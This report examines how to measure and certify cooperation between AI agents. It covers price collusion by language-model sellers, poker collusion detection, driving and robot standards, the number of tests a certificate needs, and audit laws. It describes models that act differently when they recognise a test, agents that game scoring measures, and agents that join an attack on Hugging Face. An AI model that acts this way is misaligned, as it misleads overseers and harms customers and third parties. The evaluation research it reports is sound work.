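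In a third experiment, 100 people judged a round in which red failed, and half of them had first seen an earlier round between the same two figures. The combined model's predictions for blue correlated with the ratings at 0.98. People who had seen the earlier round blamed red more (73 out of 100, compared with 44), because red should have learned what to expect from blue.

A measure based only on outcomes would therefore miss much of what people consider when they give credit for help. It would give the same score to a blue figure that cleared the path on purpose and one that cleared it while trying to block it. This is a problem for anyone who reports the score to the public as a measure of helpfulness, but less so for someone who only wants to know how much difference the agent made, which participants also cared about.

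The experiments don't show which baseline people use. Wu and colleagues asked what would have happened without blue, not what a selfish blue would have done. These baselines are nearly the same in their game, because blue gains nothing for itself, so a selfish blue would have no reason to move.

They also suggest why intentions might matter. Someone who planned to bring about a result would probably have done so in slightly different circumstances too, while someone who caused it by accident might not have. On this view, asking about motives is partly asking what the agent would do next time.

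### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. A model that cooperates because it benefits from doing so may respond to a test as it would to a partner that can retaliate, and may behave better in the test than elsewhere.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, trained two models not to take covert actions such as lying or secretly sabotaging work. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the rate at which the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments showed that reasoning about being in a test made o3 less likely to act covertly, so recognizing tests may explain part of the improvement.

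The rise in mentions seems too small to explain most of it, unless models often recognise a test without mentioning it, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned them unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. In the credits experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a test or simulation in only 4 of 400 responses, although some prompts stated that it was in an evaluation.

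*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best among their own company's models.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. This conflicts with the result for o3, and the effect may vary between models and tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise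 the evaluation.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It might cheat a trading partner it takes for a fictional character and still deal honestly with real customers. An assessor who suspects that a model recognised the test therefore can't correct for this by lowering every score. Records of the system's behaviour in real use would be better evidence.

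### When reliable behaviour is enough

Some assessors would say that motives do not matter if the system behaves reliably where people use it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* makes a similar point about models whose actions significantly affect the world, for which "the behavior itself is ultimately what counts". An assessor can learn about a machine's motives mainly from how it behaves under other conditions. If those conditions will never arise, it is hard to see what a buyer gains from knowing the motives.

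Judging a system by its behaviour alone seems enough for a company that runs every robot in a warehouse, has watched them for months at real work, and doesn't plan to change the robots or the layout. Behaviour is also enough where the incentives to cooperate are secure. A selfish agent's cooperation may even be easier to rely on, since an assessor who knows the payoffs can calculate when it will stop. Operators also don't always want an agent to care about others. Cassel and colleagues warn that an agent concerned about other agents' welfare may have a motive to shield them from monitoring or shutdown.

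The argument is weaker for systems that will meet conditions nobody can test beforehand. In a *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that proof of moral competence in AI models "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They also think that current tests don't provide this proof, so for now an assessor who relies on motives has weak evidence too.

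In an online market where sellers rate purchasing agents after every sale, the operator doesn't need to know why the agents deal honestly as long as the ratings stay in place. But years of honest dealing under the ratings provide little evidence about what the agents would do if the operator allowed anonymous trading. The operator could first try anonymous trading on a few small sales, and keep the ratings for any sale too large to risk.

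## When does cooperation harm people outside the group?

Any measure of cooperation must specify whose welfare counts, because the same act can be cooperative or uncooperative depending on who is included. Barnett and colleagues describe cooperative behaviour as "conducive to the good of the group", which leaves open who belongs to the group. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where only the players gain or lose, but it matters a great deal when the agents sell something, because their actions also affect customers, who aren't players.

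Suppose two firms charge the same high price. Each earns 5, and their customers gain 2. If the focal firm undercut its rival, it would earn 7, the rival would earn 0 and the customers would gain 6. A self-interested firm that considered only today's sales would undercut, so undercutting is the baseline.

| Who counts, and how | High price | Undercutting | Score for keeping the price high |
|---|---|---|---|
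| The two firms, added up | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| The customers only | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Firms and customers, added up | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Firms and customers, smallest payoff | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Keeping the price high is cooperative if only the firms count, and uncooperative if the customers' gains count equally. If a unit of customers' gain is worth *w* times a unit of profit, the score is 3 − 4*w*, which is negative only when *w* is above 3/4. A measure can include the customers and still favour the high price. The one in the last row does, because it depends only on the smallest payoff, and the high price saves the rival from getting nothing.

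### When people want agents to compete

Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out a research agenda for achieving cooperation between AI systems, but it notes that we generally want firms to compete on price. It adds that some approaches to AI safety also rely on competition between AI systems. One is debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a human judge. If the debaters cooperated, each could keep quiet about the flaws in the other's argument, and the judge might never hear of them.

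AI systems under test have already worked together against an outsider. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A measure that considered only effects on the agents could have rated their help for one another as cooperation.

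Outsiders can also benefit from cooperation. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AI systems each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each system's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equal. The people who want a good service are not players, and they benefit most when both systems choose 7. Each system then gets 9, but either could get 10 if it alone dropped to 6, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

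A system that stays at 7 beside a partner at 7 scores +2 if only the two systems' payoffs count (18 against 16). If the quality of the service counts as a third payoff, the system scores +3 (25 against 22). The choice of group makes little difference here because the outsiders want what the two systems jointly want. It matters more when two sellers cooperate, because their customers want the opposite of what the sellers jointly want, at least on price.

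### Sellers run by language models

Firms increasingly let software set their prices, and some evidence from real markets suggests that this can hurt customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Assad and colleagues that petrol margins in Germany rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran this 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts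 led to prices above the competitive level. One led to profits close to a monopolist's, while the other, which included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices. The researchers report that these results also hold with GPT-5.2.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run. Plans to avoid price wars are probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one. But the agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices.

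Measuring cooperation against a self-interested baseline can miss collusion when rivals retaliate. Suppose that in the two-firm example the rival would match any price cut from the next period onwards, leaving each firm with 1 per period. A selfish firm would then keep its price high as long as the chance of another period was above one in three. If the focal firm does the same, it scores 0 whether or not the measure includes customers, because a selfish firm would have harmed them just as much. A regulator therefore can't take a zero as reassurance, since the most stable kind of collusion, in which no seller would gain by leaving, would always score zero.

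Economists avoid this problem by changing the baseline. They compare the whole market's profits with what the sellers would earn at the single-period Nash equilibrium, when none of them has to worry about retaliation. Lee uses such an index, where 0 is the profit at that equilibrium and 1 is the profit of sellers acting together as a monopolist.

Lee's experiment had four sellers in each market. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from one of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek Flash model. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had one copy of each model. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run. The table gives the sellers' total profit and the customers' gain, which is the value of their purchases to them minus what they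 paid. In the same units, customers would gain 0.36 at the monopoly price and 1.02 at the competitive price.

| Sellers in the market | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.764 | 0.353 | 1.117 |
| Four Claude | 0.706 | 0.499 | 1.205 |
| Four Gemini | 0.673 | 0.235 | 0.908 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.439 | 0.861 | 1.300 |
| One of each | 0.335 | 0.978 | 1.313 |
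| Four GPT | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.545 |

The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers did best for the sellers. The market with one of each was second worst for the sellers but best when everyone is counted. The GPT market was near the bottom on every measure. Its profits were low because prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers were competing.

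Something similar happened in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers. Prices stayed fixed at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it was bad for the sellers as well as their customers.

Lee's formulas also let us check whether the reversal in the two-firm example depends on its made-up numbers. If four sellers all charge the monopoly price, one of them would earn the most over a single period by cutting its price to about 1.6. Keeping the monopoly price instead scores +0.14 if we count only the sellers and −0.03 if we also count the customers. The sign reverses again, but the negative score is small because the sellers gain most of what the customers lose from the high price.

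The seller that helps the others most by keeping its price high may gain little itself. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, which was enough to give DeepSeek much higher profits. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Lee points out that a regulator who looks for the firm with the largest profits will find a follower rather than the firm that raised the price, which gained relatively little.

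### How general are these results?

A model's tendency to keep prices high can depend on how a firm uses it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language-model agents that read the full record of both sellers' prices and set a price each period could keep prices high when they played each other. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

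Bichler and colleagues also tested seven standard learning algorithms against one another. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices, but when both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the maximum. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications.

It is less clear how much a firm's instructions matter. The two prompts Fish and colleagues used led to very different prices, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) claims that reasoning models' bias towards collusion largely overrides the intentions firms express in their prompts. It also claims that the models' written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared ways of governing sellers, with 90 runs of each. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced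 collusion but a ban written into the prompt did not.

Mixing different agents doesn't reliably protect customers either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. But in Lee's experiment, only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than single-model markets were on average. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market made it more collusive.

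In some other markets, language-model sellers are good for customers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers that, like car mechanics, know better than the buyer what the buyer needs. They often charged much less than human sellers had in earlier experiments, and consumers usually got substantially more of the gains from trade than the sellers did. When a market performs badly, collusion may not be the reason. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied markets in which both buyers and sellers make offers. It found that markets of language-model agents came less close to the competitive equilibrium than human markets did, and it treats collusion as only one of several possible obstacles.

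### Catching partners at the poker table

Poker forbids players to work together, so an investigator there has to look for cooperation as evidence of wrongdoing. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built a method that needs no description of what collusion looks like. It estimates how much each player can expect to win at every point in a hand, assuming that everyone continues with a standard strategy. When a player acts, the method records how the action changes each player's expected winnings, and adds up these changes over the hand. Here is part of their example, with three players:

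| | Effect of A's actions | Effect of B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 |
| On B | +8 | −6 |
| On C | −5 | −7 |

A and B each seem to hurt themselves and help each other. The researchers calculate two scores from such a table. The first is the sum of A's and B's effects on themselves and each other, which is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The second measures how much better A and B treated each other than they treated C. A's effect on B was 13 higher than its effect on C, and B's effect on A was 20 higher than its effect on C, so the second score is 33.

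To test the method, they created 14 computer players, including one strong and one weak pair of colluders, and had every possible group of three play a million hands. They trained the colluders to value a partner's winnings 0.9 times as much as their own. In Baumann's terms, this is a welfare weight of 0.9, but applied only to the partner. With one way of estimating expected winnings, the first score ranked the two colluding pairs first and second out of 91 possible pairs, and the second score ranked them second and third. The weak colluders lost money overall, so an investigator who looked only for big winners would have missed them.

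The pair at the top of the second ranking was not colluding on purpose. The researchers had included players that always favoured whoever sat on a particular side of them, to imitate poor players whose mistakes happen to help someone. Like measures of cooperation, the score measures the effects of players' actions, not their reasons for them. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide whom to investigate first, and don't claim that it proves collusion.

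This is very close to a measure of cooperation that counts only two of the three players. If it counted all three, the total would always be zero, because whatever one poker player wins the others lose, and nobody could score as cooperative. Whether helping a partner in a way that harms the other players counts as teamwork or cheating depends on the rules. In bridge, people play in declared pairs, and helping a partner beat the other pair is the aim of the game.

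Cuervo and Alzate rewarded agents for mutual information between their actions as a sign of cooperation, but *Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games* treats the same statistic as a sign of collusion.

The poker scores would need changes before a regulator could use them on sellers. The second score compares how a player treats its partner with how it treats everyone else, so it could reveal a seller that competes less hard against one rival than against the others. It would miss a market in which all the sellers compete less hard against each other. The table would also have to include customers, with an estimate of what each price costs them.

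### Who should count, and who should decide?

The narrowest choice is to count only the effects on the agents being assessed. This is reasonable for warehouse robots if the way they divide the work affects nobody else. It also makes measurement easy, since the assessor usually already has the agents' rewards. It is a bad choice for sellers, because it gives the best scores to those who help one another most at their customers' expense.

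Counting the effects on users can still leave out customers, because the user of a pricing agent is the firm that runs it. In the two-firm example, counting the users gives +3, the same as counting the team. Customers would be included only if they used their own agents, and even then an assessor who looked at each side of the market separately could miss the harm. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents, and consumers lost out without any agreement having been made.

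The remaining option is to count everyone whom the agents' behaviour affects. This seems the best default for any public claim that a system is cooperative, because people who hear the claim will probably assume that it covers them. But it is much harder to apply. Besides customers, a price can affect suppliers, employees and people who can no longer afford the product, and an assessor has to decide whom to leave out. The total can also be positive even when outsiders lose. If undercutting in the two-firm example gave the customers 4 instead of 6, keeping the price high would score +1 with everyone included, although the customers would be 2 worse off. An assessor should therefore calculate both the total and the outsiders' separate gain or loss.

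A company can reasonably choose who counts as part of the group in its own engineering tests. It has a much weaker claim to choose when cooperation harms outsiders, because it could improve its score by leaving them out. A marketplace operator may not be neutral either, since it may earn more from higher prices if it takes a percentage of each sale. Customers have usually not agreed to any rules, unlike poker players, who accept the rules when they sit down.

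For sellers, competition law has already made part of the choice by protecting competition even when the firms would be better off not competing. Using software doesn't excuse a firm. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the law doesn't cover everything that a measure might count as harmful. Lee notes that it generally requires an agreement, and agents that only watch each other's prices may never have made one. Legislators could extend the law to such cases, and they have a better claim than an assessor or a firm to decide whose losses matter.

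## What would a certificate of cooperation have to state?

A score describes how an agent behaved in some tests, but a buyer or platform operator wants to know how the agent will behave afterwards, often with partners that nobody has tested. A certificate therefore has to describe the tests in enough detail for readers to judge how closely they match their own situation.

### From a score to a claim

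"This agent scored +1" is true of an agent that cooperated once with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, and also of one that cooperated ten times in a row with tit-for-tat. To turn the score into a claim that others can rely on, the assessor has to fix eight things:

- The definition of cooperation, including the welfare function.
- The group whose welfare counts .
- The baseline, such as a selfish agent or a default action.
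- The horizon.
- The settings and co-players in the tests, including the prompt and the platform's rules.
- The threshold, which is the score an agent needs in order to pass.
- The confidence, or how strongly the results support the claim.
- The version of the software.

A different definition, group, baseline or horizon can turn a positive score for the same behaviour into a negative one. The threshold matters just as much, because no cook in Overcooked can pass if it is above zero, and a purely selfish agent passes everywhere if it is exactly zero. A threshold of zero supports the claim "leaves the group no worse off than a selfish agent would", but a buyer who reads only the word "cooperative" will expect more.

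An average can also hide serious failures. An agent that scores +2 in 95 episodes and −20 in five averages +0.9. The certificate should therefore give both the average and the share of episodes in which the agent fell below the threshold. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, the certificate should also split the average into what the others gained and what the agent's own user gave up, since the user usually pays for the agent.

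### How many tests are enough?

Let an episode be one complete run of a setting, which the agent either passes or fails. If the agent fails a proportion *p* of the time and the episodes are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, the assessor needs enough episodes that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record:

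0.99ⁿ < 0.05

The smallest whole number that works is 299, for which the chance is about 4.95%.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular agent. If assessors used this test on many agents that fail at least 1% of the time, fewer than 5% of them would pass. The probability that a certified agent fails that often also depends on how many such agents developers submit.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
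|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The assessor has to choose a column before starting. Suppose an assessor plans 299 episodes but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass this test about 7.6% of the time, so the claim of 95% confidence would be false.

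Good agents will also often fail the test. An agent that fails only once in 200 episodes has a 22% chance of completing 299 without a failure, so its developer will be tempted to try again. But repeated attempts help bad agents too. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A certificate that omits the number of attempts is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

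Independent episodes are hard to obtain. Ten rounds with a partner that remembers the earlier ones count as one episode, not ten. Repeated episodes with the same partner also reveal little about other partners. Suppose an agent always fails with one partner in ten and never with the others. An assessor who draws ten partners at random and runs 30 episodes with each has a 35% chance of missing every partner the agent fails with, and so of seeing 300 episodes without a failure. To make the 1% claim about partners in general, the assessor would need 299 different partners drawn at random from all those the agent will meet, which is impossible when some of them do not exist yet.

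A test result holds only for settings and partners like those in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its dealings with impatient partners and never with patient ones. If 5% of the test partners are impatient, its failure rate is 0.5%. In a market where 40% are impatient, it is 4%. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli warns that an agent may show a property in one group of partners but not in another. Running more episodes with the same partners would not reveal this, nor would it reveal that an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test.

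### What two existing standards let an assessor check

Standards bodies have already defined "cooperative" and "collaborative" for vehicles and robots. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2025) covers automated vehicles that communicate with each other, with roadside equipment or with other road users' devices. According to the document, this cooperation is meant to improve safety and traffic flow.

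J3216 sorts this cooperation into four classes. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the 2021 wording, in which cooperation increases with each class from A to D. The table's right-hand column lists checks that the definitions seem to make possible.

| Class | What happens | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | A vehicle transmits facts about itself and what its sensors detect | Whether the messages are accurate and arrive in time |
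| B: intent-sharing | A vehicle transmits what it plans to do, such as change lanes | Whether it then does so |
| C: agreement-seeking | Vehicles propose plans to each other and accept or reject them | Whether a vehicle replies, and whether it carries out what it accepted |
| D: prescriptive | A vehicle follows a specific instruction, for example from a transport authority | Whether it does as instructed |

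An assessor can make all these checks by comparing messages with actions and events on the road, without knowing what anyone gains or why the vehicle acted as it did. Agreements are the hardest to check. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) allows a vehicle to depart from a plan if circumstances require it, so an assessor would have to decide which departures to excuse.

These classes are clear, but they leave out most of what a buyer might mean by cooperation. A car meets the description of Class B if it transmits its plan to cut in and then cuts in, and FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) does not require other vehicles to act on what they receive. Class D involves the most cooperation, yet according to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) it needs no willingness to cooperate, only an earlier understanding that the vehicle will follow commands. Tuomela's account of cooperation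 requires a shared intention and a cooperative attitude, so Class D would hardly count as cooperation under it.

SAE International's 2021 edition is a good model in one respect, because it limits the horizon to decisions made while driving. It excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. A car could therefore merge perfectly with its neighbours and still choose a route that slows everybody down, like the travellers in the Braess' paradox example.

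J3216 is an information report that defines terms, but a tester needs more than definitions. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) provides a procedure for proof-of-concept tests, in simulation or on a test track, of one use of Class D, in which roadside infrastructure directs vehicles as they merge. Turning a class of cooperation into a test required choosing a single manoeuvre.

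Manufacturers had been selling "collaborative robots" that could work next to people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) no longer uses that term in the second part of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. It describes only applications as collaborative, because risk depends on the whole application. An application includes the robot, its tool, its program, the objects it handles and the supporting machinery. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. An arm that is safe to stand beside when it carries the tissues could therefore be dangerous when it carries the bolt.

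An assessor can check such an application by physical measurement. The standard covers monitoring the robot's speed and its distance from people, limiting its power and force, guiding it by hand, and verifying limits on contact with the human body. These requirements concern injury and do not address whether the robot helps the person beside it, so "collaborative" here means roughly "safe enough to work with".

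Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, expects the change to affect how companies certify and market these machines. Neither ISO 10218 nor J3216 provides for certifying that an AI agent seeks mutual gains or gives weight to other people's interests. The work that comes closer is still research. It includes *Certifying cooperation*, with its grid of laser beams, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, which argues for certifying such agents.

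### Does the certificate belong to the agent or to the setting?

ISO's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to software agents, because a platform's rules can change what is rational for every agent on it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), the computer scientist Emanuel Tewolde calls such rules cooperation mechanisms. They make mutually beneficial outcomes stable without changing what the agents want.

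Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that partner 3. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 3 instead of 0, so a selfish player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If the assessor counts these payments, cooperating scores 0 against a self-interested baseline, as it does with reward exchange.

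Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms in a test called CoopEval. With repetition, the same agents meet again, so each can respond to what the other did before. With reputation, agents change partners but can see a new partner's record. With mediation, an agent can delegate its decision to a third party, which chooses a move based on which other agents have also delegated. The researchers proved that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, any of the four mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium. Each player's strategy in this equilibrium remains a best response even after someone has deviated.

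Six language models then played one another in five mixed-motive games. The models and games stayed the same while the mechanism changed. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives averages over four social dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative result.

| Mechanism | Average performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with a longer chain of past partners | 0.227 |
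| Reputation, with the partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

A certificate issued to one of these models after tests with contracts would be badly misleading on a platform without contracts, since almost all the cooperation came from the setting. The differences between mechanisms are less certain, because Tewolde tested only one or two versions of each and expects that other versions could rank differently.

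The results are also a reason not to certify the setting alone, because a platform could have excellent rules that a particular agent fails to understand. Every mechanism had a cooperative equilibrium, but the models fell far short of it with reputation, where they had to interpret a record and decide what it implied. Giving them more information made them do worse. Tewolde suggests that contracts worked better because they make the changed incentives explicit.

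Which agents succeed in a market may also depend on its rules. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out, and average performance fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, average performance rose above 0.99. If this happens in real markets, owners could soon replace an agent certified for cooperating without such support.

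A certificate should therefore probably cover an agent in a particular kind of setting. ISO 10218 shows one way to divide the work. Its first part covers the robot, which it treats as partly completed machinery, and its second part covers the finished application. Similarly, an agent's developer could publish test results for the agent, and a platform could publish what Tewolde calls a mechanism card. The card would describe what the mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, how the tested version works, how well it performed and what safety failures testers saw. An assessor could use both documents but would still have to test the agent on the platform.

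This would require a lot of testing. Twenty agents and ten platforms make 200 agent-platform pairs, and testing each pair for 299 episodes would take 59,800 episodes in total. Platforms with the same rules could share a certificate, and a small platform might reasonably accept a weaker claim, such as a failure rate below 5%. The mechanism card would also have to report harm to outsiders, because Tewolde notes that agents might collude in ways that harm other people. Tewolde is still studying whether mechanisms that support useful cooperation make such collusion easier.

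### How an honest certificate can mislead

A developer who knows how the assessor calculates the score can train an agent to maximise it. Suppose the assessor judges each round of the ten-round game with tit-for-tat separately and adds up the scores. No sequence of moves then scores higher than defecting in every other round, starting with the first, so training on this measure would produce an agent that repeatedly breaks off cooperation and then restores it. Training agents to hand each other more onions carries a similar risk.

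Judging the whole game at once removes this fault, but an agent may still learn to be generous only in the settings and with the partners on the test. The assessor could keep the final settings secret, as the Concordia organisers did, and add a measure that the developer didn't train on. If the agent does well on the measure it trained for and badly on the other, it has probably learned the test. Examining each property through many different tasks, as Tilli proposes, would also make it harder to prepare for any one of them. The certificate should state what the developer knew about the test beforehand.

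Updates cause a more ordinary problem, because a change to a language-model agent's model, prompt, memory or tools can alter its behaviour. In the experiment with credits and shutdown, describing the situation as a repeated evaluation made GPT-5.6 Sol much less generous. The company that sells an agent may not control all of these parts if it rents the model from a supplier, who can replace it. The certificate needs to identify every part, and it should lapse when one changes. If an agent keeps its memory between jobs, its behaviour can also change without any update, so the assessor must either clear the memory before each episode or test agents that have been at work for some time.

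An assessor can't reuse the 299 clean episodes to certify a new version, so a developer who releases an update every month would need 3,588 episodes a year to keep the 1% claim current. That may be affordable if the tests involve only software agents. If they involve people, it probably isn't, and the developer might have to choose between frequent updates and a strong certificate.

A certificate may not hold with new partners, even if the agent never changes. Stastny and colleagues' agents did almost perfectly with partners that maximised the same welfare function and got nothing with partners that maximised a different one. The certificate may also change how partners behave. If it is public and shows that an agent cooperates whatever its partner does, a selfish partner can safely defect. An agent that retaliates is harder to exploit, but it may punish a partner that was following a different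 idea of fairness.

Other agents might also trust a certificate too easily. Tewolde describes experiments in which language models received a score for how similar they were to their partner. They generally cooperated more as the score rose, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was random. Agents that treat certificates the same way would respond to a worthless one almost as they would to a good one. A platform that shows agents each other's certificates should therefore check the certificates itself.

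### What audit laws require

Governments have begun to require audits of AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Later that month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The act was modelled partly on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither requires annual independent audits.

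The engrossed (pre-enactment) version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives large developers until 2028 to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to begin hiring an auditor each year. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the section of the act that sets these duties and how good its internal controls are. That section sets no requirements for how agents treat one another.

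Some conduct between agents could still come within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be extortion or theft, including theft by deception, if a person did it. Swindling other companies' agents might qualify, but only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The definition does not include keeping prices high or everyday failures to cooperate. The audit duty also applies only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million, so a small firm that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model would not need an audit.

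The bill's rules for auditors would be more useful for designing a certificate of cooperation. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe the method and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill's rules on updates are weaker. Developers must publish new information when they release a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides what counts as substantial and describes in its own framework how it does so. For a certificate, the assessor should make that decision.

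Other legislators are considering independent auditors. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Such organisations might be suited to issuing cooperation certificates if they first had a definition of cooperation to apply.

### A specimen certificate

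Tern is an invented agent that arranges meetings for its user by exchanging messages with other people's scheduling agents. For each meeting, the two people privately rate every possible time from 0 to 10 for convenience, and both get 0 if their agents fail to agree. The results below are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Tern 2.3.1, with the model version, prompt and tools in an annex, and its memory cleared before each episode |
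| Claim | In meetings like those tested, Tern leaves the two people worse off in total than a selfish agent would less than 1% of the time |
| Definition and group | The sum of the ratings that the two people who are to meet gave the agreed time |
| Baseline | The agent that gets its own user the highest rating, given how the other agent responds |
| Horizon | One meeting, from the first message to an agreement or the end of the talks |
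| Setting | A platform that shows when each person is free and allows 20 messages |
| Co-players | Twelve scheduling agents named in an annex, with one drawn at random for each episode |
| Threshold | A score of at least 0 in every episode |
| Result and confidence | No failures in 299 episodes, which supports the claim with 95% confidence |
| Average score | +2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.5): the other person gained 2.9 and Tern's user gave up 0.8 |
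| Testing history | First attempt; the developer knew the measure but had not seen the test meetings |
| Expiry | After six months, or when any part of the system or the platform's rules changes |

A purely selfish agent would also meet the threshold, so Tern's average score is the main evidence that it does more than self-interest requires. A buyer can see from the same line that Tern's user gets slightly less convenient meetings as a result.

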